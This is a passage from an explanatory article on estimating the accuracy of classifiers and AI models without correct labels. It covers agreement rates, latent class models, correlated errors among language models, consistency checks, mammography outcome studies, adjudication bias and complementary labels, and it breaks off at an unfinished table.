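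Checking for subtler failures takes many more oracle labels, because only items on which the vote is wrong are informative, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Suppose the vote on a two-class task is wrong on 6% of items and the model corrects 65% of those mistakes. A developer needs a sample of about 65 mistakes to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that the model corrects more than half. Finding that many takes oracle labels for about 1,100 randomly chosen items. A developer with 1,100 labels has less need for the certificate, because the same labels would measure a model's oracle accuracy to within 1.6 points if it is right about 92% of the time, and would show directly how often the annotators were right on the same items.

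## What can be learned with no correct labels?

Suppose a hospital has three programs that classify skin photographs as melanoma or nevus, but no biopsy results. The hospital can run all three on the same photographs and count how often each pair agrees. If the programs make independent errors, those counts are enough to calculate how accurate each one is. A dermatologist could replace one of the programs, because the calculation is the same for people and programs. This method gives an estimate of each classifier's accuracy, whereas the method of Xu and colleagues gives only bounds.

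### Three classifiers and three agreement rates

Let *p*ᵢ be the oracle accuracy of classifier *i*, and assume for now that it is the same on melanomas as on nevi. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

agreement = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives a quantity that splits into two factors:

*c*ᵢⱼ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1)

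Each factor measures how far a classifier is above chance, from 0 for a guesser to 1 for a perfect classifier. Three classifiers form three pairs, which makes three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels everything about classifiers 2 and 3:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of photographs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *c*₁₂ = 0.48, *c*₁₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂₃ = 0.24.

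| | (2*p* − 1)² | 2*p* − 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Classifier 2 | 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Classifier 3 | 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16 | 0.4 | 70% |

The square roots can also be negative. Taking −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, and three classifiers with those accuracies would agree just as often as these do. Choosing between the two solutions therefore requires assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance. That is reasonable for ordinary skin photographs, but less so for a test made up of questions that people usually get wrong.

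The method needs more items than ordinary testing does. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% margin for classifier 1 is about five points either way, compared with just under two points with correct labels. Matching that precision takes about seven times as many photographs, which may be affordable because no biopsies are needed. If classifiers 2 and 3 are both close to chance, *c*₂₃ is close to zero and the estimate for classifier 1 becomes very unstable.

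### When one class is harder than the other

Many classifiers do better on one class than on the other. Suppose half of the photographs show melanomas, and three classifiers each recognise every nevus but only 60% of melanomas, with independent errors among the melanomas. Each is 80% accurate. Any two agree on all the nevi and 52% of the melanomas, or 76% of all the photographs, so the formula puts their accuracy at 86%. This is too high because the formula assumes that errors are independent across the whole test, but these errors all fall on melanomas and are independent only within each class. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, points out that a solution published by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell in 2014 makes this mistake.

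Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use covariances instead of agreement rates. Score each "melanoma" answer as +1 and each "nevus" answer as −1. The covariance of two classifiers is the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. In the example the average product is 0.52 and each classifier's average answer is −0.4, so the covariance is 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, which gives the right accuracy of 80%. In general,

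covariance of *i* and *j* = (1 − *b*²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here πᵢ is the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and *b* is the share of melanomas minus the share of nevi. If the classes are equally common, *b* is zero and balanced accuracy equals accuracy. If they aren't, *b* may still be known, as when epidemiologists know how common a disease is. When it isn't known, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from a similar covariance among three classifiers at a time, provided that any three err independently within each class.

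Dawid and Skene had already handled unequal classes in 1979, in a paper on rating doctors who reviewed patient files. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, write out a version of their algorithm, which works for any number of classes:

1. Give every item a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct, and calculate how common each class is and how often each classifier gives each answer for each class.
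3. Relabel every item with the class that best explains the classifiers' answers, given those rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 3 gives better classifiers more weight. If the two classes are equally common and each classifier is equally accurate on both, a classifier with accuracy *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Together, the two weaker ones can just outvote the best one, but they couldn't if it were 91% accurate. So the algorithm can choose one classifier's answer over that of the other two, which a majority vote of three never does, and a superhuman model would often be the one that disagrees. Jaffe and colleagues note that the algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

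All of these methods need at least three classifiers. Hui and Walter (1980) developed a method that needs only two diagnostic tests, but uses them on two populations with different disease rates. Within each population, the results fall into four groups (both tests positive, both negative, or one of each in either order), which gives three independent percentages. The two populations together give six, which equals the number of unknowns: two disease rates, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test.

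A hospital with one dermatologist and one program could do this with photographs from screening and from a specialist clinic. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) notes that methods using several populations assume the tests are equally accurate in all of them. That assumption is doubtful here because melanomas found by screening may be smaller and harder to recognise than those at the clinic.

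### How close do the estimates come?

Three classifiers can answer a two-class question in eight patterns. Corrada-Emmanuel's method, algebraic evaluation, counts how often each pattern occurs and solves exactly for the share of each class and for each classifier's accuracy on each class. As before, there are two mirror-image solutions.

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) tested this on 20,000 records from a US census survey. Three small neural networks predicted whether each person had a job. The accuracies below follow from the counts he published.

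| | Actual accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Network 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Network 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The algebraic estimates are within a point of the truth, while using the majority vote as an answer key overrates the two weaker networks by about nine points. But Corrada-Emmanuel built the networks to suit the method. He trained them on separate records and gave each one different facts about the people, after trying about 100 ways of dividing the facts to find one that made the errors nearly independent. Someone without correct answers could train networks the same way but couldn't measure whether their errors were nearly independent.

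His 2023 tests were less favourable. Each used 1,000 items, 400 from one class and 600 from the other. On artificial data, the estimated accuracies on each class were within five points of the true ones. On UCI Adult, a standard set of records about people, one trio of classifiers produced an equation with no real solution. Another trio produced a solution that looked normal but was badly wrong. Calculating overall accuracy from his figures gives an estimate of 68% for a classifier that was actually 74% accurate and 79% for one that was 71% accurate, so the estimates rank the two in the wrong order.

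An equation without a real solution proves that the errors weren't independent. Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a stricter check for irrational solutions. Every accuracy on a finite test is a fraction, so an irrational solution proves that the errors weren't exactly independent on that test. This check is too sensitive to be much help, because chance alone will nearly always produce some correlation on a particular test. It would have flagged the artificial data, where the estimates were good.

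Platanios and colleagues combine agreement rates with logical constraints between categories. Their programs read noun phrases and decide whether each one names a city, an animal, a bird and so on. Nothing is both a city and an animal, and every bird is an animal, so some combinations of answers must contain a mistake. With six programs and seven mutually exclusive categories, their estimates deviated from the true error rates by 0.152, compared with 0.238 for a majority vote. They call this measure a mean but define it as a sum over the programs, so the typical estimate was off by either about 2.5 percentage points (if it is a sum) or about 15 (if it is a mean).

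On a similar task without the logical rules, their method had a deviation of 0.0037 and the majority vote had 0.0047. Dawid and Skene's method had 0.071, so modelling each classifier's errors in more detail can make the estimates worse.

Jung and Lease compared methods on ten programs that classified documents as relevant or irrelevant to a search. For three of four measures of performance, the estimated scores correlated strongly with scores based on expert labels. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did no better than scoring each program against answers drawn at random from all ten, though both did better than scoring against the majority vote. A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates were close, because they could all have been too high by the same amount.

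### When classifiers share mistakes

In the first example, classifiers 2 and 3 were 80% and 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of photographs. The next table shows how the three estimates change if classifiers 2 and 3 are wrong together more often, while classifier 1 still errs independently and each classifier's true accuracy stays the same.

| Photographs that 2 and 3 both get wrong | Agreement of 2 and 3 | Estimate for 1 (true 90%) | Estimate for 2 (true 80%) | Estimate for 3 (true 70%) |
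|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 62% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 9% | 68% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| 12% | 74% | 78% | 92% | 78% |
| 20% | 90% | 72% | 105% | 87% |

Three extra shared mistakes per hundred photographs are enough to put classifier 2 ahead of classifier 1 in estimated accuracy. With six extra, the best classifier ties with the worst. The formula gives classifiers 2 and 3 higher estimates because they often agree, and gives classifier 1 a lower estimate because it disagrees with them. Only the last row contains an impossible value, which would show the user that something is wrong.

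If classifier 1 is a superhuman model and the other two are dermatologists with similar training, the model seems worse than one of the dermatologists. A model that is ten points less accurate than a dermatologist seems superhuman if the dermatologist is classifier 1 and the other two classifiers are models with similar training.

A fourth classifier makes it possible to check for this. Four classifiers form six pairs but have only four unknown accuracies, and if all errors are independent,

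*c*₁₂*c*₃₄ = *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ = *c*₁₄*c*₂₃

If only classifiers 2 and 3 share mistakes, the last product is larger than the other two. But the check can't detect a mistake that everyone tends to make. Suppose the popular answer is wrong on 20% of photographs, and three dermatologists independently give the popular answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. They agree with one another as often as the classifiers in the first example did, so the formula gives those same figures as their accuracies. Their true accuracies are 74%, 68% and 62%. A program that always gave the oracle label would match the popular answer on 80% of the photographs, so the formula would rate it at 80%, below the first dermatologist. All three products would still be equal, so the check wouldn't reveal the problem, and adding more dermatologists of the same kind wouldn't help.

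### Asking one model ten times

Developers often ask a language model the same question several times and combine the answers as though they came from different annotators. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how this affects a latent class model, a type of method that treats the correct label as hidden, as Dawid and Skene's does. Seven openly available language models each judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning problem matched the reference answer, ten times per item. The study used three versions of the instructions and two sets of items, for a total of 42 settings. Human labels existed for every item, but the latent class model didn't use them.

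The standard latent class model assumes that the ten judgements are independent given the correct label. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a model accepts, missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. It also underestimated the total error rate, the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, in every setting. The median underestimate was 0.31, on a scale where guessing gives 1.

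The judgements were far from independent, because a model that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Zhang and Martinez measure this with the correlation ρ between two judgements of the same item, and convert *N* judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For one model, ρ was 0.885, so its ten judgements were worth 1.12 independent ones. By this formula, no number of repetitions would be worth more than 1.13. Across all the models and instructions on the first set of items, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

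Zhang and Martinez's version of the model estimates ρ along with the error rates, which requires at least five judgements per item. On the first set of items, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels in about 90% of settings. But the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with four for the standard model, so they leave the rate largely unknown. On the second, harder set, they contained the value in only 57% of settings. Most of the misses were in settings where the classifier accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The method assumes that the classifier accepts right answers more often, so in those settings it picks the wrong one of the two mirror-image solutions.

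### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models instead of one should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed how hundreds of language models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
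|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same design. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. This makes it harder to use several of the best models to estimate one another's accuracy.

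Some of this similarity may come from errors in the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, two models that both give the oracle label are counted as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models than with weak ones. Kim and colleagues' figures can't separate these cases from real shared mistakes.

More recent measurements vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

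*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Each model answered every question five times, and answers from the two models in a pair were compared. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. The errors of some pairs are therefore much closer to independent than those of others, but identifying those pairs this way requires the correct answers.

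### When a model contradicts itself

Consistency checks can also reveal errors in a single classifier, without requiring independent errors. Turning a photograph of a skin lesion upside down doesn't change the correct diagnosis. If a model answers "melanoma" for one version and "nevus" for the other, at least one answer must be wrong, whatever the lesion is.

Suppose a model gives different answers for a share *v* of such pairs. Each of those pairs contains at least one mistake, and each pair has two answers, so

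average error rate ≥ *v*/2

A model that answers differently for the original and turned photographs in 6% of pairs is wrong on at least 3% of all the photographs, because at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Using more versions of each photograph can raise this minimum. A square photograph has eight orientations, counting mirror images. If the model answers "melanoma" for five of them and "nevus" for three, at least three of the eight answers are wrong.

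The same argument applies to people. When doctors in the study by Guan and colleagues graded a retina photograph again, they gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. If each photograph has one correct grade, their average accuracy on those photographs was at most 85.4%. This is the earlier cap of (1 + mean agreement)/2, applied to one doctor grading twice instead of two annotators.

Fluri and colleagues generalize this idea. A consistency check needs a relation between inputs that people can verify, and a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If the model's answers break the second relation, at least one of them is wrong. They used four such relations to test Leela, the chess program whose evaluations sometimes changed when they rotated the board. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

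| What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions tested | Changed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

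If two ratings should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. The figure in the first row is high partly because Fluri and colleagues tried seven altered boards for each position and kept the largest difference. Some of the failures would matter in a real game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

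Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program that looked for positions likely to cause contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many as random sampling. This kind of search is good for finding faults, but the *v*/2 rule then gives a minimum error rate only for the positions the search picked. To learn about ordinary positions, a tester has to sample them at random.

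### Forecasts and bail decisions

Consistency checks are also useful when the correct answer doesn't exist yet. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Forecasts of the 100-metre world record can't be slower for later years, because a record can only improve. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often broke such rules. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current forecasters, but the same checks still apply to current forecasters.

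Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues followed this up in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by measuring how much money a forecaster would be certain to lose if it bet on its contradictory forecasts. Suppose it gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. By its own forecasts, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first party wins, and for a similar ticket on the second. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back at most a dollar, so it is certain to lose at least 20 cents. Among the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes.

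The legal checks are less conclusive than the chess checks, which follow from the rules of the game. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record. Most people would call that a mistake, but the check relies on a rule about how judges ought to decide. If that rule has exceptions, a violation doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

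### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks can show that a model's accuracy is below some level, but not that it is above one. A program that labels every photograph "nevus" is perfectly consistent, even on a test made up entirely of melanomas, where it is wrong every time. Consistency checks alone therefore can't prove that a model is more accurate than people, because that requires a lower limit on the model's accuracy.

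How much of a model's error the checks find depends on whether it repeats its mistakes. On a two-class task with error rate *w* and correlation ρ between the model's errors on the two versions of an item,

*v* = 2*w*(1 − *w*)(1 − ρ)

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors on the two versions are independent, it contradicts itself on 18% of pairs, and the check proves an error rate of at least 9%, close to the true 10%. If the correlation between its errors, ρ, is 0.885, as for one of the models that Zhang and Martinez tested, it contradicts itself on only 2.1% of pairs, and the check proves an error rate of only about 1%. Zhang and Martinez repeated identical questions, and changing the input would probably expose more contradictions. But a low rate of contradictions could mean either that the model is accurate or that it makes the same mistakes every time.

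Developers can also remove contradictions without making the model more accurate. A program could turn every photograph to a standard orientation before classifying it, and so give all eight versions the same answer. It would pass every rotation check but still make all the same mistakes on the standard versions.

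## Can later outcomes or better experts supply the correct answers?

Researchers can sometimes find out some of the correct answers. In breast screening, biopsies and later outcomes reveal what the person reading the scan couldn't know. In other tasks, better experts can re-examine the disputed items, or specialists can identify answers that are definitely wrong.

### Waiting for the outcome

In breast cancer screening, radiologists read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall some women for further tests, which may end in a biopsy. The others return for their next screening. Doctors call a cancer found before then an interval cancer. A researcher who waits a few years can label the old mammogram "cancer" if a biopsy confirmed one at the time or during those years, and "no cancer" otherwise. Radiologists can be wrong by these labels, so a model can outperform them.

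*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) used such labels to test a Google program on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. The researchers deliberately chose a US sample with a higher proportion of cancers than normal screening would include. A mammogram counted as "cancer" if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the US. They compared the program's decisions with those radiologists had made at the time.

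| Program compared with radiologists | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1.2 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| False negatives | 2.7 points lower | 9.4 points lower |

In a separate test, the program also outperformed each of six radiologists. But its lead in the UK was over the first of the two radiologists who read each scan. The study claimed only that the program was not worse than the two readers' joint decision by more than a set margin. The evidence that the program beat a single reader was therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat the aggregated label.

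Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the work. McKinney and colleagues had published no code and had left out basic training settings, such as the learning rate for two of the program's three networks. The critics argued that if the scans had to stay private, the researchers should at least have released the predictions and labels. McKinney and colleagues replied with the missing settings and pointed out that any researcher can apply for access to the UK data. They declined to release the model, citing patient privacy and the regulation of medical devices.

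The figures may be right despite the objection, but researchers would need a trial, rather than a study of old scans, to learn what happens when radiologists act on a program's output.

### The MASAI trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of such a trial, MASAI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read each high-risk mammogram and one read each of the others, with the program's help in finding suspicious areas.

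The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

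The researchers mainly wanted to check that using AI didn't lead to more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is below the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as their limit, so the result counts as "non-inferior". The news site ecancer reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, a stronger claim than the data support. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031).

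MASAI compares two ways of working. Radiologists read every scan in both groups, so the trial doesn't measure how accurate the program would be on its own.

### Cancers that nobody looks for

An outcome label of "no cancer" means only that nobody found cancer. Women with normal-looking mammograms rarely have a biopsy, so a slow-growing tumour can go undetected for the whole follow-up period.

The MASAI figures give an idea of how many cancers this affects. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the control group this is 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or 74%. But the AI group had 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 6.76. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the control group probably had another 1.2 undetected cancers per 1,000. Including those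 lowers its sensitivity to 5.0 / 7.95, or 63%. The AI group must have had undetected cancers too, so its sensitivity of 80.5% is also too high.

Chance could account for some of the difference of about 65 women. Some of the extra tumours might also never have caused symptoms. Finding those doesn't help the patient, although "cancer" is still the correct label. The European position paper says most of the extra tumours are unlikely to be of this kind, because they were mostly small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

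Hidden cancers can put a good model at a disadvantage in a study of old scans. When a radiologist flagged a scan at the time, it led to tests that could prove the radiologist right, but no tests follow when a model flags a scan years later.

| | Cancers | Flagged by radiologists | Flagged by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after the radiologists' recall | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Came to light during follow-up | 15 | 0 | 8 |
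| Stayed hidden | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | | 50/65 = 77% | 53/65 = 82% |
| True sensitivity | | 50/80 = 63% | 63/80 = 79% |

The model's true lead is 16 points, but the study finds a lead of only 5 points and counts ten of the model's correct answers as false alarms.

Labels that depend on what radiologists found can also exaggerate progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. But it did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. It gave its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

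Some interval cancers may be impossible to see in the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 82 cases (69%). A model might still pick up signs in those mammograms that radiologists can't see.

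Finding the hidden cancers requires giving women with normal mammograms a better test, such as MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites a Dutch trial in which inviting women for MRI halved the number of interval cancers. Scanning a random sample of women with normal mammograms would give a fair estimate of what the radiologists and the model both miss. But if about 1.2 in 1,000 have a hidden cancer, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about six such cancers.

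Following up only the women whom the model alone flags costs less. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD sent scans with a high AI score to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed them. This could catch some cancers that both radiologists had missed, but the radiologists at the meeting still decided whom to recall, so a tumour that only the model could detect might remain unconfirmed.

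### Re-examining the disagreements

Many tasks have no later outcome. The usual substitute is adjudication, in which better experts re-examine items and decide the correct answers. To save time, they often review only the items where the model and the people disagree.

Suppose a model and a panel each label 1,000 items in a two-class task, and the adjudicators never make a mistake.

| | Items | Do the adjudicators see them? |
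|---|---|---|
| Both right | 920 | no |
| Both wrong | 30 | no |
| Only the model wrong | 20 | yes |
| Only the panel wrong | 30 | yes |

The 30 mistakes that the model and the panel share look like agreement, so they count as correct. The adjudicators find 20 mistakes by the model and 30 by the panel, which gives accuracies of 98% and 97%. Both estimates are three points above the true figures of 95% and 94%, for the same reason as in a one-sided audit of label errors, but the one-point difference between them is correct.

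The adjudicators can correct the accuracy estimates by also checking a random sample of the agreements. If they checked 200 of the 950, they would find about six mistakes. This would lower the model's estimated accuracy to about 95%, give or take two points, and would take 250 expert labels instead of 1,000.

The one-point lead may still be luck. McNemar's test can check this using only the adjudicated disagreements. With 30 items in the model's favour and 20 against, the statistic is (10 − 1)² / 50 = 1.62, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. Two equally accurate labellers with 50 disagreements would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. A significant result would require a split of at least 33 to 17. If the model's true lead is one point and the disagreement rate stays the same, an 80% chance of a significant result requires about 3,900 items, of which the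 adjudicators would see about 200.

### When the adjudicators make mistakes

Real adjudicators make mistakes. If they are right on 80% of the disputed items, regardless of whether the model or the panel is correct, they decide on average for the model on 28 items and for the panel on 22. This shrinks the model's measured lead from 1.0 to 0.6 points but leaves the order unchanged.

Mistakes that the adjudicators share with the panel are more damaging. Suppose the adjudicators recognise the correct answer on all 20 items where the panel is right, but on only half of the 30 where the model is right. They then decide for the panel on 35 items and for the model on 15. The model now seems two points worse than the panel, a statistically significant difference. This could easily happen with a superhuman model, because the adjudicators probably trained the same way as the panel.

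Showing the adjudicators which answer came from the model introduces another bias. Suppose a model and a panel are each right on 25 of 50 disputed items. If adjudicators who would otherwise be right defer to the model on one in five of the items it got wrong, they award it 30 items and the panel 20. That is the same split as in the original example, although the model has no real lead here. If they defer just as often when the true split is 30 to 20, the result is 34 to 16, which is statistically significant. The bias can also favour people, if adjudicators distrust the model. Hiding the source of each answer and presenting the two in random order prevents both biases, as long as the adjudicators can't recognise the model by its style.

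Makers of medical tests faced the same problem long before developers of AI models did. A new test for an infection may be better than the older test that researchers compare it with. Some researchers therefore retested only the samples on which the two tests disagreed, and used the retest to correct the older test's results. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution.

Retesting only the samples on which two tests disagree can make a worthless test look accurate. A new test that flips a coin for each of 1,000 samples will match the older test on about 500, and these count as correct without a retest. If the retest is also a coin flip, it will agree with the new test on about half of the other 500, giving the new test an apparent accuracy of about 75%.

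The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, has warned against discrepant resolution. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a draft of the FDA's guidance said that discrepant resolution alone was inadequate for judging a new test against an imperfect standard. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), has a section on statistically inappropriate practices and an appendix on this practice.

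The guidance also says that manufacturers should report sensitivity and specificity only if they compare the new test with a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Otherwise, they should report "agreement". By that rule, a classifier's score against the votes of online workers would be called an agreement rate rather than accuracy. Statisticians also use latent class models to estimate accuracy without a reference standard, but these models need assumptions about how the tests' errors are related.

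### Specialists who can only rule answers out

An adjudicator has to know more than the people who disagreed. For problems that span several fields, there may be no such person. For example, a cardiologist may be certain that a patient's heart isn't the cause of an illness without knowing what is.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses answers of this kind to estimate a model's accuracy. Each item has *K* possible answers, each in one specialist's field.

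1. For each item, pick one of the *K* specialists at random.
2. Ask whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the item has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, it has a complementary label, which is an answer known to be wrong.
4. Among the items with complementary labels, calculate *q*, the share on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer.

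A model that is right always avoids the ruled-out answer. A model that is wrong has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the random choice of specialist makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. So the model gets caught on one in every *K* − 1 of its mistakes, and

error rate = (*K* − 1)(1 − *q*)

Subtracting this from one gives Yin and colleagues' estimator:

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

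If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of items, its error rate is 3 × 5% = 15%, so its accuracy is 85%.

A "no" contains less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more items. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary labels takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) complementary labels, where *A* is the model's accuracy.

| Options | Complementary labels per ordinary label, model 95% accurate | Model 50% accurate |
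|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 29 |

With four options and an accurate model, this method needs about as many answers as elimination, which takes three "no" answers to settle a single item. Its advantage is that no item needs more than one specialist.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on language models using published sets of questions. They used 300 complementary labels per test, or 120 for GPQA, and averaged three runs. For the last column, they added ordinary labels and more complementary ones, and gave more weight to the more precise of the two estimates.

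| Questions | Accuracy with all correct answers | From complementary labels (standard deviation across runs) | From both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% (1.5) | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% (12.5) | 78.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 59.2% (3.8) | 65.1% |
| MATH, answer only | 44.2% | 48.4% (10.8) | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% (2.8) | 83.9% |

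The averages are mostly close, but a single run on MMLU-Pro could easily be off by ten points. The method did worst when the model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, a task the model got right only about a fifth of the time. On the smaller version of that test, the estimate from complementary labels was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, so it gives almost no information about the model's accuracy.

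Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels in these experiments from the known correct answers instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well specialists can rule answers out. The estimator is very sensitive to specialists' mistakes because it multiplies each one by *K* − 1. If specialists rule out the correct answer on 2% of items, a perfect model gets an estimated accuracy of 94% with four options and 70% with 16. Yin and colleagues mention biased or uncertain specialists and overlapping fields as problems for later work.

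These mistakes are most likely on the items where a superhuman model would outperform the specialists. A cardiologist who doesn't recognise a rare heart disease will rule it out, and a model that correctly diagnoses it will be marked wrong. If the specialists never make such mistakes, they could together find every correct answer by elimination. The method can therefore show that a model is more accurate than any one specialist, but not that it is more accurate than the whole group.

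### When the best experts still disagree

Some photographs of skin conditions have no biopsy, and dermatologists give a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. Their lists often differ. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) argue that reducing the lists to one reference label per photograph hides this uncertainty and makes models look more accurate than they are. They use the lists to estimate the probability of each diagnosis, and average a model's score over the possible answers.

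For example, 100 photographs might each have two possible diagnoses. Based on the dermatologists' lists, the more probable diagnosis has a probability of 95% for 80 of the photographs and 60% for the other 20. If these probabilities are accurate, the more probable diagnosis is correct for 76 of the 80 photographs and 12 of the 20.

| | Score against the favourite | Score averaged over possible answers | Oracle accuracy |
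|---|---|---|---|
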